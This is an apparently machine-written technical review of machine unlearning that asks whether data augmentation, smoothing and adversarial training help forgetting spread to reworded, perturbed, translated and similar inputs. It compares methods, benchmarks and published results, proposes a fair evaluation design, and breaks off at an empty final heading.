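# Do data augmentation, smoothing and adversarial training improve machine unlearning?

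## Machine unlearning and robustness training in brief

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training samples from a trained model. Demand for it first came from privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which let people request the deletion of their data. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Developers have since turned to unlearning to remove copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge, such as how to engineer a pathogen.

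Robustness training makes a model treat similar inputs the same way, so that adding a little noise to a photograph or rewording a question doesn't change how the model responds. Unlearning often works on the exact samples to be forgotten but not on close variants of them. Several research groups have therefore tried to use robustness techniques to extend forgetting to those variants.

### The standard an unlearned model has to meet

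The forget set, $D_f$, contains the training samples to remove. The retain set, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, is the rest of the training data $D$, on which the model should keep working. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (Falcao and Cordeiro, 2025) defines the task using two models. A training algorithm $A$ produced the original model, $\theta_o = A(D)$, from the full data, and would have produced the retrained reference, $\theta_r = A(D_r)$, from the retain set alone. An unlearning algorithm starts from $\theta_o$, has access to both sets, and must produce a model whose outputs are as close as possible to those of $\theta_r$.

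The retrained reference usually still classifies the forget samples correctly. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed a random tenth of the training data from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and trained an image classifier from scratch on the rest. It correctly labelled 94.76% of the forget images and 94.26% of the held-out test images, generalising to both groups without having seen either. A method that drives accuracy on a random forget set to zero has therefore gone further than retraining would, and evaluations of this kind favour methods that come close to the retrained reference on several measures at once. These are usually accuracy on the forget set, retained accuracy (accuracy on the retain set after unlearning), accuracy on held-out test data, and the score of a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether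 a given sample was in its training data.

The original papers describe "unlearning accuracy" differently. In *SalUn*, it means 100% minus accuracy on the forget set. Falcao and Cordeiro describe it as accuracy on the forget set, but the 5.21% they report for their retrained reference makes sense only as an error rate.

Exact unlearning guarantees that the model retains nothing from the forget set. Full retraining does this, and so do schemes that save checkpoints during training and later redo only part of it. Fan and colleagues also put certified methods in this group, because their error has a provable bound. Approximate unlearning briefly adjusts the existing weights and guarantees nothing, so only measurement can show how well it worked. People use it because it is faster. On CIFAR-10, retraining took 43 minutes and most of the approximate methods took under three.

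The retraining standard is hard to apply to large language models. Retraining one is mostly impractical, and when the target is a field of hazardous knowledge, nobody has a complete list of the samples the model learned it from. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For biology, they assembled a forget set from relevant research papers as a stand-in for the model's unknown training samples. Without a retrained model for comparison, they counted unlearning as successful when accuracy on the questions fell towards the 25% expected from guessing.

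### The base methods

Most approximate methods minimise a sum of two terms. In the notation of Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still behaves well on the retain set, and it is often the ordinary training loss. The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much forgetting to trade for retention. The methods below differ mainly in their choice of $\ell_f$.

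Fine-tuning trains the original model a little longer on the retain set $D_r$, with no forget loss, in the hope that the model loses what it learned from the forget samples. Random relabelling trains the model on the forget samples with randomly chosen wrong labels. SalUn (saliency unlearning) measures how sensitive the loss on the forget set is to each weight and freezes the weights whose sensitivity is below a threshold, usually the median. It then applies random relabelling and ordinary training on the retain set to the remaining weights.

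Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. Training lowers the prediction loss and gradient ascent raises it, which amounts to minimising

$$\ell_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$.

Fan and colleagues compared these methods on the random tenth of CIFAR-10. The average gap in the last column is the mean distance from the retrained reference across the four measures, in percentage points.

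| Method | Accuracy on forget set | Retained accuracy | Held-out test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.76 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.37 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 3.78 |
| Random relabelling | 92.39 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 7.15 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.31 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 4.12 |
| SalUn | 97.15 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 1.15 |

After fine-tuning or gradient ascent, the model still fit the forget images almost as closely as the retained ones, so it had forgotten very little. Random relabelling did reasonably well on accuracy, and its large gap from the retrained reference came mostly from the membership inference attack, where it scored 37 against the reference's 13. Retained accuracy barely changed for any method, but this was an easy case. When the forget set grew to half of the data, SalUn still had the smallest gap of the methods in the table, 2.65 points, but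 its retained accuracy dropped to 94.28% while retraining stayed at 100%.

On language models gradient ascent has a worse problem. Its loss has no floor: the model can always make the forgotten answer less probable, and the push stays about as strong after the sample is gone as before. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. On TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 invented authors, gradient ascent improved forgetting for a short stretch, after which general performance fell to zero and the model produced gibberish. Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), takes a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and keeps only the rejected half. The forget samples are the rejected answers:

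$$\ell_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_o}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and $\beta > 0$ is a setting. The loss is never negative. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the factor is about 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues report that NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results on TOFU when the forget set contained at least half of the data.

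Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the model's answers alone and works on its hidden states, the vectors of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give it in compact form, here with a single weight $\lambda$:

$$\ell_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\|z_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\,\|z_\theta(x) - z_{\theta_o}(x)\|^2$$

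The first term moves the hidden state $z_\theta(x)$ of a forget sample towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by a constant $c$. The second keeps the hidden states of retain samples close to those of the original model. RMU comes from the WMDP project. One version of the project's paper presents the method as Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which uses a less arbitrary direction, the difference between the model's hidden states for "You are a novice at" some topic and "You are an expert at" it. The choice of direction seems fairly flexible. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one associated with truthfulness, and the resulting models both unlearned and did better on a test of truthful answers.

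### Robustness training as one template

Ordinary training keeps the loss low at each training sample. Robustness training keeps it low in a neighbourhood around the sample, and there are two common ways to do so. Let $v$ be the thing that changes, $\delta$ the change, and $\ell(v+\delta)$ the loss after it. Training can then minimise the average over random changes or the worst change within a radius $\rho$:

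$$\text{averaged:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim q}\big[\ell(v + \delta)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case:}\quad \min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\; \ell(v + \delta)$$

The distribution $q$ might be Gaussian noise or a set of random crops. For text, the plus sign loosely denotes a change such as rewording, and the model trains on a randomly drawn altered version of the sentence.

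The average and worst-case objectives can differ sharply. Suppose a question has a hundred rewordings, and the forget loss is 0.1 on ninety-nine of them and 5 on the last, which still produces the old answer. The average loss is 0.149, which makes the unlearning look nearly perfect, but the maximum is 5. The average may be enough if the goal is only to stop the model from stating a fact unprompted, but the maximum matters if users are likely to search for the one phrasing that works. Training against the worst case takes more compute because every update must first search for the harmful change.

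The changing thing $v$ can be the input, a hidden state or the model's weights, which gives six combinations.

| What changes | Averaged over random changes | Worst change within a set size |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data augmentation; random noise on the input | Adversarial training |
| Hidden states | Manifold smoothing; Random Noise Augmentation | Adversarial training on hidden states |
| Weights | Randomized smoothing of the weights | Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) |

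Data augmentation means training on altered versions of samples, such as cropped images or reworded text. Manifold smoothing adds small random noise to hidden states during training, so that the model's behaviour changes gradually between similar inputs. Adversarial training searches for the perturbation of a limited size that raises the loss most, then trains on it. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) keeps the loss low under the worst small change to the weights, which it approximates in practice with one step along the gradient. Randomized smoothing of the weights uses random changes instead.

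Fan and colleagues applied SAM, which perturbs a model's weights, to unlearning as a defense against relearning, not as a way to extend forgetting to similar inputs. A short round of further training on a few dozen forget samples can bring back supposedly forgotten content, and a relearning test checks for this. Such training moves the model to a nearby point in weight space. Whether smoothness in weight space also leads to smoothness over inputs is an empirical question.

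Robustness training can be applied to either half of the unlearning objective, the forget loss or the retain loss. A low forget loss means that the model has forgotten, so keeping it low over a neighbourhood should widen the forgetting. Keeping the retain loss low over a neighbourhood should instead protect ordinary behaviour from side effects. Dang and colleagues do the latter with Random Noise Augmentation, which adds small Gaussian noise to the hidden states of retain questions only. They chose this because they found that a single word from the forget set, appearing by accident in a harmless question, could make an unlearned model misbehave. These techniques can also be applied before anyone requests a deletion. Falcao and Cordeiro used the same data augmentation for the original model, the retrained reference and the unlearned model, so any effect they saw cannot be attributed to the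 unlearning step alone.

### Borrowing from robustness training

In January 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues addressed this question directly in *Forgetting Similar Samples*. They had found that unlearning a sample leaves the influence of its near-copies in the model, even after retraining from scratch. They turned to robustness training because it gets a broad effect from a limited number of samples, and borrowed data augmentation and manifold smoothing. For image models, they used "augmentation" in an unusual sense, to mean finding the images in the retain set most similar to the target and removing those as well. For language models, they added Gaussian noise to the target samples' hidden states during unlearning and combined this with rewordings of the target. They call these methods potential solutions, and most of their paper is about diagnosing the problem. The other groups had different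 aims, so their results bear only indirectly on the spread of forgetting. Falcao and Cordeiro wanted to get closer to the retrained reference, Fan and colleagues wanted forgetting to survive further training, and Dang and colleagues wanted to protect harmless questions.

A technique improves unlearning only if it widens forgetting without harming retained accuracy in the same model, compared with the same base method without the technique. Forgetting is wider when the influence of the forget samples also disappears from neighbours that the unlearning run did not use. Neighbours are inputs close to a forget sample, such as perturbed copies, rewordings or similar training samples. One overall accuracy figure is not enough to measure retention, because the model should keep its behaviour on some neighbours, called retained neighbours, and losing correct behaviour there is over-forgetting. When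 Li and colleagues applied CUT to a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the biological weapons questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, however, the scores for virology and computer security dropped steeply. The retain set was general encyclopedia text, which gave the method no way to distinguish introductory virology from dangerous virology. Li and colleagues had also collected retain sets specific to biology and computing, but did not use them because unlearning worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set.

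## Deciding which neighbouring inputs should be forgotten, and how to test it

A deletion request names particular training samples, but how far beyond them the forgetting should reach depends on the reason for the request. When a patient withdraws a scan, the model should stop depending on that scan, but it can still recognise the disease from other patients' scans. When a developer wants a model to forget a dangerous laboratory procedure, the model should not reveal it however the question is worded, regardless of which documents taught it.

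### Four kinds of neighbour

| Neighbour | Example | Correct behaviour after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed copy of a forget sample | The forget photograph with slight noise | The response that the retrained reference gives |
| Reworded question about a forget sample | The same question in other words, in several steps or in another language | An answer no better than the retrained reference gives |
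| Similar sample still in the training data | A crop of the forget photograph | Unchanged if the request covers only the named samples; forgotten if it covers their content |
| Retained neighbour | A photograph of a different person who looks alike | The same correct response as before unlearning |

Unlearning should not aim for low accuracy on perturbed copies of the forget images, because the retrained reference tends to get the originals right anyway and would presumably do nearly as well with a little noise added. The concern is an unlearned model that recognises these copies better than the reference does, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls residual knowledge.

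It is easier to decide whether reworded questions should be forgotten when the forget set holds facts that appear nowhere else, such as TOFU's invented biographies. The retrained reference model was never trained on those facts, so it can't state them however the question is worded. With real facts, the reference model may have learned the answer from a document outside the forget set.

A similarity score cannot determine whether a retain-set sample that closely resembles a forget sample should be removed or protected. For example, a crop of a withdrawn photograph and a photograph of the person's twin might be equally close to the original. Someone has to decide from the terms of the request before unlearning starts, because the decision determines both the forget set and the data used to retrain the reference model.

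### What happens when similar samples stay in the training data

Xu and colleagues built four datasets to study this. Existing datasets contain many similar samples but rarely document which ones belong together, so the researchers made the similar samples themselves.

Each of their three image sets has 500 images, taken from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) or CIFAR-10. In each set, three images are targets for deletion. They made five variants of each target by dividing the image into two-by-two-pixel blocks and blacking out a random share of them: 30% for the digits, 10% for the clothing and 5% for CIFAR-10. The other 482 images are ordinary.

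The text set has 5,000 question-and-answer pairs from PKU-Alignment, a collection for safety research. Xu and colleagues picked 50 targets and used a language model to rephrase each one 100 times. After discarding refusals and malformed results, they kept 50 rewordings per target. Those 2,500 rewordings make up half the set, so the targets are repeated far more than most forget samples would be in practice.

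They tested the image models with data reconstruction, an attack that recovers training images from a model's weights. They ran the attack before and after unlearning, and each time used SSIM (structural similarity index measure) to compare the target with the closest recovered image. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. If the score is high before unlearning and low afterwards, the model has forgotten the target.

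For language models they used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the answer in the dataset. The score on the rewordings $S(x)$ of a target $x$ is the average

$$\mathrm{KM}(M, S(x)) = \frac{1}{|S(x)|} \sum_{(q,a) \in S(x)} \mathrm{ROUGE}(M(q), a)$$

where $M(q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ and $a$ is the answer on file. They compared the score after unlearning with two earlier ones, from just before unlearning and from before the model had trained on the dataset at all. They took a return to the lowest level as complete forgetting.

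The image models were tested with two unlearning methods, retraining from scratch and fine-tuning on wrong labels. The language models, which had 1 to 3 billion parameters, were tested with eight methods based on gradient ascent, NPO, training on random answers and direct arithmetic on the weights. Nobody retrained a language model without the targets.

After Xu and colleagues deleted a target image and retrained, the attack recovered the masked variants about as well as before, which is unsurprising because the variants were still in the training data. In the language models, the scores on rewordings nearly always fell between the two earlier levels. The one exception in the results for the smallest Llama model was a method that had destroyed the model's ability to answer those questions. The intermediate scores mean that some of the forgetting did spread to the rewordings, although Xu and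 colleagues conclude that unlearning one target has minimal impact on them.

The similar samples also made the targets harder to remove. Retraining sharply lowered the target's SSIM score when the image set contained no variants, but the score stayed high when the set contained the five masked variants. Variants made with random noise gave the same result on the digits. In the language models, almost all targets also kept a higher ROUGE score after unlearning if their rewordings had been in the training data. The exceptions included some runs on OPT-1.3B, which Xu and colleagues attributed to unlearning methods that barely worked on that model, with or without the rewordings.

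In a third experiment, Xu and colleagues left the rewordings out of training and used them only as test questions. After unlearning, the models answered these questions less well than just before unlearning, but still better than before they had trained on the dataset. This result is the paper's best evidence that forgetting spreads poorly to rewordings. A retrained reference would have scored close to the level before training, because it could have learned nothing useful for these questions from the remaining data, except perhaps the general style of a reply. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the result to similar samples that the methods had failed to remove from the training data, but this can't be the cause because that data contained no rewordings.

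### Whether retraining can fail

Xu and colleagues go further and argue that even retraining from scratch is not enough, because unlearning means removing a sample's complete influence and the retrained image models could still reveal something close to the target.

This conflicts with the usual standard, the retrained reference. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark for image classifiers, and *The Unseen Threat* accept that standard, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) calls it the "gold standard" and trains a separate reference for every scenario. Under this standard, the reference can reflect anything learnable from the retained samples, including information about the deleted one.

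The dispute is over two meanings of "influence", and mutual information can express both. Mutual information, $I(x; M)$, measures how much knowing $x$ reveals about $M$. Let $x$ be the deleted sample, $D_r$ the retain set and $M_r$ the model retrained on $D_r$.

A sample's influence can mean the difference it makes when everything else stays fixed, or whatever somebody could learn about it from the model. Retraining never uses $x$, so $I(x; M_r \mid D_r) = 0$ and $x$ has no influence in the first sense. But if $D_r$ holds five masked copies of $x$, then $I(x; M_r)$, its influence in the second sense, can be large. Both statements are true of the same model, so no experiment can decide between the two definitions.

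The reconstruction test follows the second reading. A masked CIFAR-10 variant shares about 95% of its blocks with the target, so an attack that recovers the variant will also score high against the target. A high score therefore can't show whether a model memorized the target or its variants, and a model retrained without the target can only have learned from the variants.

Xu and colleagues support their position with a theorem, which states that a similar sample $x_j$ has less influence on the model once the target $x_i$ is known. They define influence as mutual information and split it into two parts:

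$$I(x_j; M) = I(x_j; M \mid x_i) + I(x_j; x_i; M)$$

The last term is the information that the two samples share about the model. The theorem follows directly if this term is positive, but the proof only assumes that it is, on the grounds that the samples are similar.

Even when two samples are similar, knowing the target $x_i$ can raise the influence of the other sample, $x_j$, on the model $M$. Suppose that each sample is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the two bits agree 90% of the time, and that the model stores only whether they differ. Neither bit alone reveals anything about what the model stored, so $I(x_j; M) = 0$. Once $x_i$ is known, $x_j$ determines what the model stored, so $I(x_j; M \mid x_i)$ is about 0.47 bits.

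The assumption is plausible, because real models trained on near-copies probably have positive shared information. Even if it holds, the theorem shows only that the influences of the two samples overlap, which doesn't imply that retraining has failed.

How much can a retrained model know about a sample it never saw? Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, worked this out for models that predict a number, such as the formation energy of a crystal. They define the deletion floor as the expected loss of the retrained reference on the deleted sample. A low floor means that the reference predicts the deleted sample well. If a similar sample remains in the training data, the reference's error on the deleted one is at most

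$$\bar{\epsilon} + \bar{L}\rho + \eta$$

where $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the largest error on the similar sample, $\rho$ is the distance between the two inputs, $\bar{L}$ is the most that predictions can change per unit of distance, and $\eta$ is the difference between the two true values. With an error of 0.02, a distance of 0.1, a maximum rate of change of 0.5 and a difference of 0.03, the reference can't be off by more than 0.10.

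One remaining relative is often enough for a retrained model to keep predicting a deleted sample well. In a test on synthetic data, Polat and colleagues deleted a sample and retrained 300 times for each family size. With no relatives left, the median loss on the deleted sample was 0.326 times the original model's ordinary test loss. It was 0.041 times that loss with one relative left and 0.020 times with fifteen.

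They also prove that an unlearned model can't be made to fail on such a sample and still match retraining closely. If the loss runs from 0 to 1 and the deletion floor is 0.1, then to push the expected loss up to 0.5, the unlearning procedure must make some outcome at least five times more likely, or five times less likely, than retraining does. This holds for the strict form of the guarantee, which makes no allowance for rare exceptions. An operator who insists that the model get the sample wrong has therefore given up on closely matching retraining.

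Retraining remains the right standard for removing a list of samples, and the failure Xu and colleagues found is better described as an incomplete list. If a masked copy carries content that the request covers, it belongs in the forget set, and the reference model should train without it too. Their remedy for images does roughly this. The person who made the request can still legitimately complain if nobody looked for copies.

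Their language experiments need a retrained model as a reference for the same reason. With 50 rewordings of a question left in the training data, a model retrained without the target would probably still answer it. Matching the score from before any training on the dataset would therefore require more forgetting than deleting the target would cause. Since the models learned the material through fine-tuning on only 5,000 pairs, repeating the fine-tuning without the target would have provided the right comparison with little compute.

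### Measuring damage near the forget set

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, studied image classifiers that had to forget an entire class. For many unlearning methods, accuracy fell further on the 2%, 5% and 10% of retained images closest to that class in the original model's internal features than on the retained images overall.

They propose a score for this damage, called OU@ε, which doesn't need any retained data. The computation starts with the forget images and perturbs each one within a distance $\varepsilon$, either with Gaussian noise or with a search for the change that raises the original model's loss most. The perturbed images lie around the border between the forgotten class and its neighbours. For each of them, the original model's probabilities show how it ranked the remaining classes. Setting the forgotten classes $C_f$ to zero and rescaling the rest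 gives

$$\tilde{\sigma}_c(x) = \frac{\sigma_c(x)}{\sum_{k \notin C_f} \sigma_k(x)} \quad \text{for } c \notin C_f$$

where $\sigma_c(x)$ is the original model's probability for class $c$. The score is the average divergence $D$ between this target and the unlearned model's own probabilities $\sigma^{u}$ over the perturbed images $x_p$:

$$\mathrm{OU@}\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{x_p}\big[D(\tilde{\sigma}(x_p)\,\|\,\sigma^{u}(x_p))\big]$$

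Suppose the model must forget cats, and the original model rates a perturbed cat picture as 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox. Removing cat and rescaling the rest to 100% gives a target of 75% dog and 25% fox. An unlearned model that matches this target scores 0. One that gives 40% dog and 60% fox scores 0.25 with the common Kullback-Leibler divergence, because it has changed the relative probabilities of two classes it should have kept.

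Incomplete forgetting also raises OU@ε, so the score makes sense only alongside accuracy on the forget set. In the example, a model that had unlearned nothing would still give 60% cat and score 0.92. The score also doesn't suit random forget sets. If the samples to remove come from every class, there is no class whose probability can be set to zero, and the score measures any change from the original model, including changes that retraining would make. Even for whole classes, it would help to report the retrained reference's own OU@ε, since retraining also moves the borders a little.

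### Rewordings, multi-step questions and other languages

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for language models rely mainly on single-step questions, which ask for one fact directly. Such questions don't test whether a model can still infer a forgotten fact by combining others.

Asif and Amiri (2025) tested more difficult versions in *OFMU*. Their method alternates between steps that increase forgetting and steps that repair performance on the retain set, with a penalty when both change the weights in the same direction. They removed 5% of TOFU from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They asked about the forgotten facts in reworded form, through questions that take two or three reasoning steps, and in a second language with the answer requested in English. Higher is better in every column.

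| Method | Forget quality, reworded | Forget quality, multi-step | Forget quality, other language | Model utility, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| OFMU | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a simplified NPO. All six methods forgot less well on multi-step and translated questions than on rewordings. The gaps are small, at 0.03 to 0.08, and come from three runs each, but they are all in the same direction.

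These figures can't be on the same scale as Asif and Amiri's main results, so comparing the two doesn't show how much forgetting the rewording undid. With the same model and forget set, gradient ascent scored $1.84 \times 10^{-119}$ for forget quality in the main results and 0.21 here. On TOFU, forget quality is normally the p-value of a test for a difference between the unlearned model and the retrained reference, and *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) counts anything above 0.1 as successful forgetting, which would include 0.21. The harder tests evidently used some other measure. The utility scores don't match either, with RMU at 0.02 in the main results and 0.58 here. The table is therefore mainly useful for comparing its own columns.

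The evidence on languages is better. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught the facts to Qwen2.5-7B in one language, then removed 1% of the authors using questions in one of the five languages. Their main method trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. A separate model judged whether each reply meant the same as the true answer, so a correct reply in unusual words still counted as a leak. The table covers questions in the language in which the model learned the facts.

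| Language of learning and testing | Score before unlearning | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning worked when it used the language of the original training data and mostly failed otherwise. English was the best substitute for German and Turkish, which share its script, but it removed only about half of the knowledge learned in those languages. Unlearning in any other language had no effect on facts learned in Chinese. Unlearning in English removed 41 points of German knowledge, while unlearning in German removed 17 points of English knowledge.

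An operator who unlearns in the right language still has to check the others. After the model learned and unlearned in English, its score on English questions fell from 93 to 3. Its score on Chinese questions fell only from 14 to about 10, and the uncertainty range included no change. The model had little to forget in Chinese, so every such result should be reported with the starting score. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* also reports uneven and asymmetric transfer between languages for Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, with a different pattern in each.

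Xiang and colleagues also found signs that the facts were still in the model. Unlearning had mostly altered the later layers, which turn internal representations into words. They recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, another model family, by adding a single fixed direction to the hidden states while the model was running, with no further training.

### Models that also see images

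In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen unlearning methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They used 500 photographs of each of ten celebrities, and tried to make the model forget three of the people and remember the other seven. For each picture, they asked for the person's name, asked again in different words, and then asked a yes-or-no question about whether it showed a particular person. The forgetting score is the percentage of wrong answers for the three people, and the retention score is the percentage of correct answers for the seven.

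| Method | Forgetting: name | Forgetting: name, reworded | Forgetting: yes or no | Retention: name | Retention: yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 22.67 | 17.00 | 2.00 | 81.14 | 99.14 |
| NPO | 99.67 | 100.00 | 99.67 | 4.71 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 99.67 | 99.67 | 15.33 | 0.86 | 46.57 |
| RMU | 54.00 | 98.00 | 23.33 | 40.57 | 94.29 |
| RAZOR | 94.00 | 93.00 | 7.00 | 40.29 | 95.00 |
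| SLUG | 95.67 | 74.67 | 11.33 | 21.29 | 95.00 |
| MMUnlearner | 100.00 | 100.00 | 59.00 | 86.86 | 99.29 |
| HFRU | 99.67 | 99.67 | 96.00 | 99.14 | 99.43 |

Rewording the question made little difference. Of the thirteen methods, only SLUG lost more than two points of forgetting. Changing the form of the question mattered much more, which an evaluation with only paraphrases would have missed. RAZOR's model failed to name the three people 94% of the time, but when given the name, it confirmed who they were 93% of the time.

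NPO seems to pass every forgetting test, but its model also forgot the seven people it was supposed to keep. HFRU, which changes only the part of the model that processes images, did well on everything. It comes from the same research group, so an outside replication would be useful.

Lin and colleagues also put a hint about the person's career before the question, without giving a name. RMU's forgetting score fell from 54 to 21 and SLUG's from 96 to 67, while HFRU's stayed the same.

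They compared every method with the original model and not with a retrained reference, so it is unclear what the yes-or-no score should be, and a higher score isn't necessarily better. A model that had never learned to recognise these people might guess. If it answered yes half the time, its forgetting score would be 50, and HFRU's 96 would be further from the reference than MMUnlearner's 59.

### A minimum design for a fair comparison

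To find out whether a robustness technique improves unlearning, an evaluation needs at least the following:

- A retrained reference that uses the same training recipe as the original model, including any augmentation or smoothing. The recipe affects what the reference knows about deleted samples. In the bound from Polat and colleagues, smoother predictions mean a smaller $\bar{L}$, so a smoother model may predict a deleted sample better from its relatives. A reference trained without the smoothing would then make the unlearned model look as if it had forgotten too little.
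- The original model with no unlearning. Polat and colleagues recommend this control because a single deletion often changes predictions so little that the untouched model already looks close to the reference.
- Separate scores for forget samples, perturbed copies, reworded questions, similar training samples and retained neighbours, each next to the reference's score on the same inputs. Retained accuracy and accuracy on held-out test data go alongside them. The rewordings should include other question formats and languages, and none of them should have appeared in the unlearning run.
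- One arm for each added technique, starting from the same base method. Xu and colleagues' remedy for language models adds both rewordings and noise, so it takes four arms to separate the effects: neither, rewordings only, noise only, and both.

When a language model is too large to retrain from scratch, the operator can run the comparison on facts it learned through fine-tuning, as TOFU does with facts about invented authors. Retraining then means repeating only the fine-tuning, without the forget set.

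The arms also need the same number of updates. Adding ten rewordings of each forget sample can mean eleven times as many forgetting steps, and the extra steps alone might widen forgetting. Comparing the reworded arm with one that repeats each original sample eleven times would show how much of the gain comes from the rewordings.

Testing on several random forget sets is also worthwhile. When Asif and Amiri repeated their TOFU comparison on five such sets, forget quality averaged 0.38 for NPO and 0.33 for gradient difference, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06, and which method scored higher could change from one set to the next. If a robustness technique adds 0.05 on a single forget set, the gain could easily be due to which examples happened to be drawn.

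## Why robustness methods might help forgetting spread, and where the argument can fail

Xu and colleagues sketch the argument for using robustness training in unlearning in a few sentences. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Robustness training makes a model behave almost the same way at every input near a training sample.
2. Unlearning gives the model a new behaviour at the forget samples.
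3. Robustness training during unlearning should therefore carry the new behaviour to the neighbours of the forget samples.

This argument is plausible but incomplete. In ordinary robustness training, a small change to the input rarely changes the correct answer (a dog with a little noise over it is still a dog), so it is safe to treat all nearby inputs alike. This may not be safe in unlearning, because nearby inputs can include some whose answers the model should retain. Uniform behaviour also extends only to the kind of change used in training. A model trained to ignore small amounts of noise may still treat a question and its translation differently. *The Unseen Threat* argues that some residual knowledge on perturbed copies is inevitable.

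The conclusion also depends on whether unlearning works on the forget samples themselves. If the model's behaviour on them is inconsistent, or it still reveals the answer in different wording, robustness methods have no successful forgetting to spread.

### How a change at one input reaches another

A model uses the same weights for every input, so a training step on one input also changes its answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived by how much. After one small step on a sample $(x_u, y_u)$, the log-probabilities at another input $x_o$ change by approximately

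$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the loss's push on the model's raw scores at $x_u$. The matrix $K$ measures how similarly the scores at the two inputs respond to changes in the weights. Most of the push carries over to $x_o$ if they respond in much the same way, and almost none does if $K$ is near zero. $A$ converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities.

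Only $G$ depends on the loss, so by this formula a forgetting step should affect the same inputs as a learning step from the same weights. The formula covers a single step. Applying it to a whole training run requires assuming, as Ren and Sutherland do, that the relative influence between inputs stays fairly stable.

The formula also predicts side effects. When Ren and Sutherland trained a small network on handwritten digits, a training step on a 4 raised the probability of "4" for other 4s and for similar-looking images of other digits. The effect was strong between 4s and 9s, so an unlearning step on a 4 would presumably disturb predictions for 9s too.

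In these terms, robustness training is meant to strengthen the link between a forget sample and its neighbours. But $K$ reflects which samples the model treats as similar, and these may not be the ones the deletion request covers.

### Whether forgetting spreads unaided

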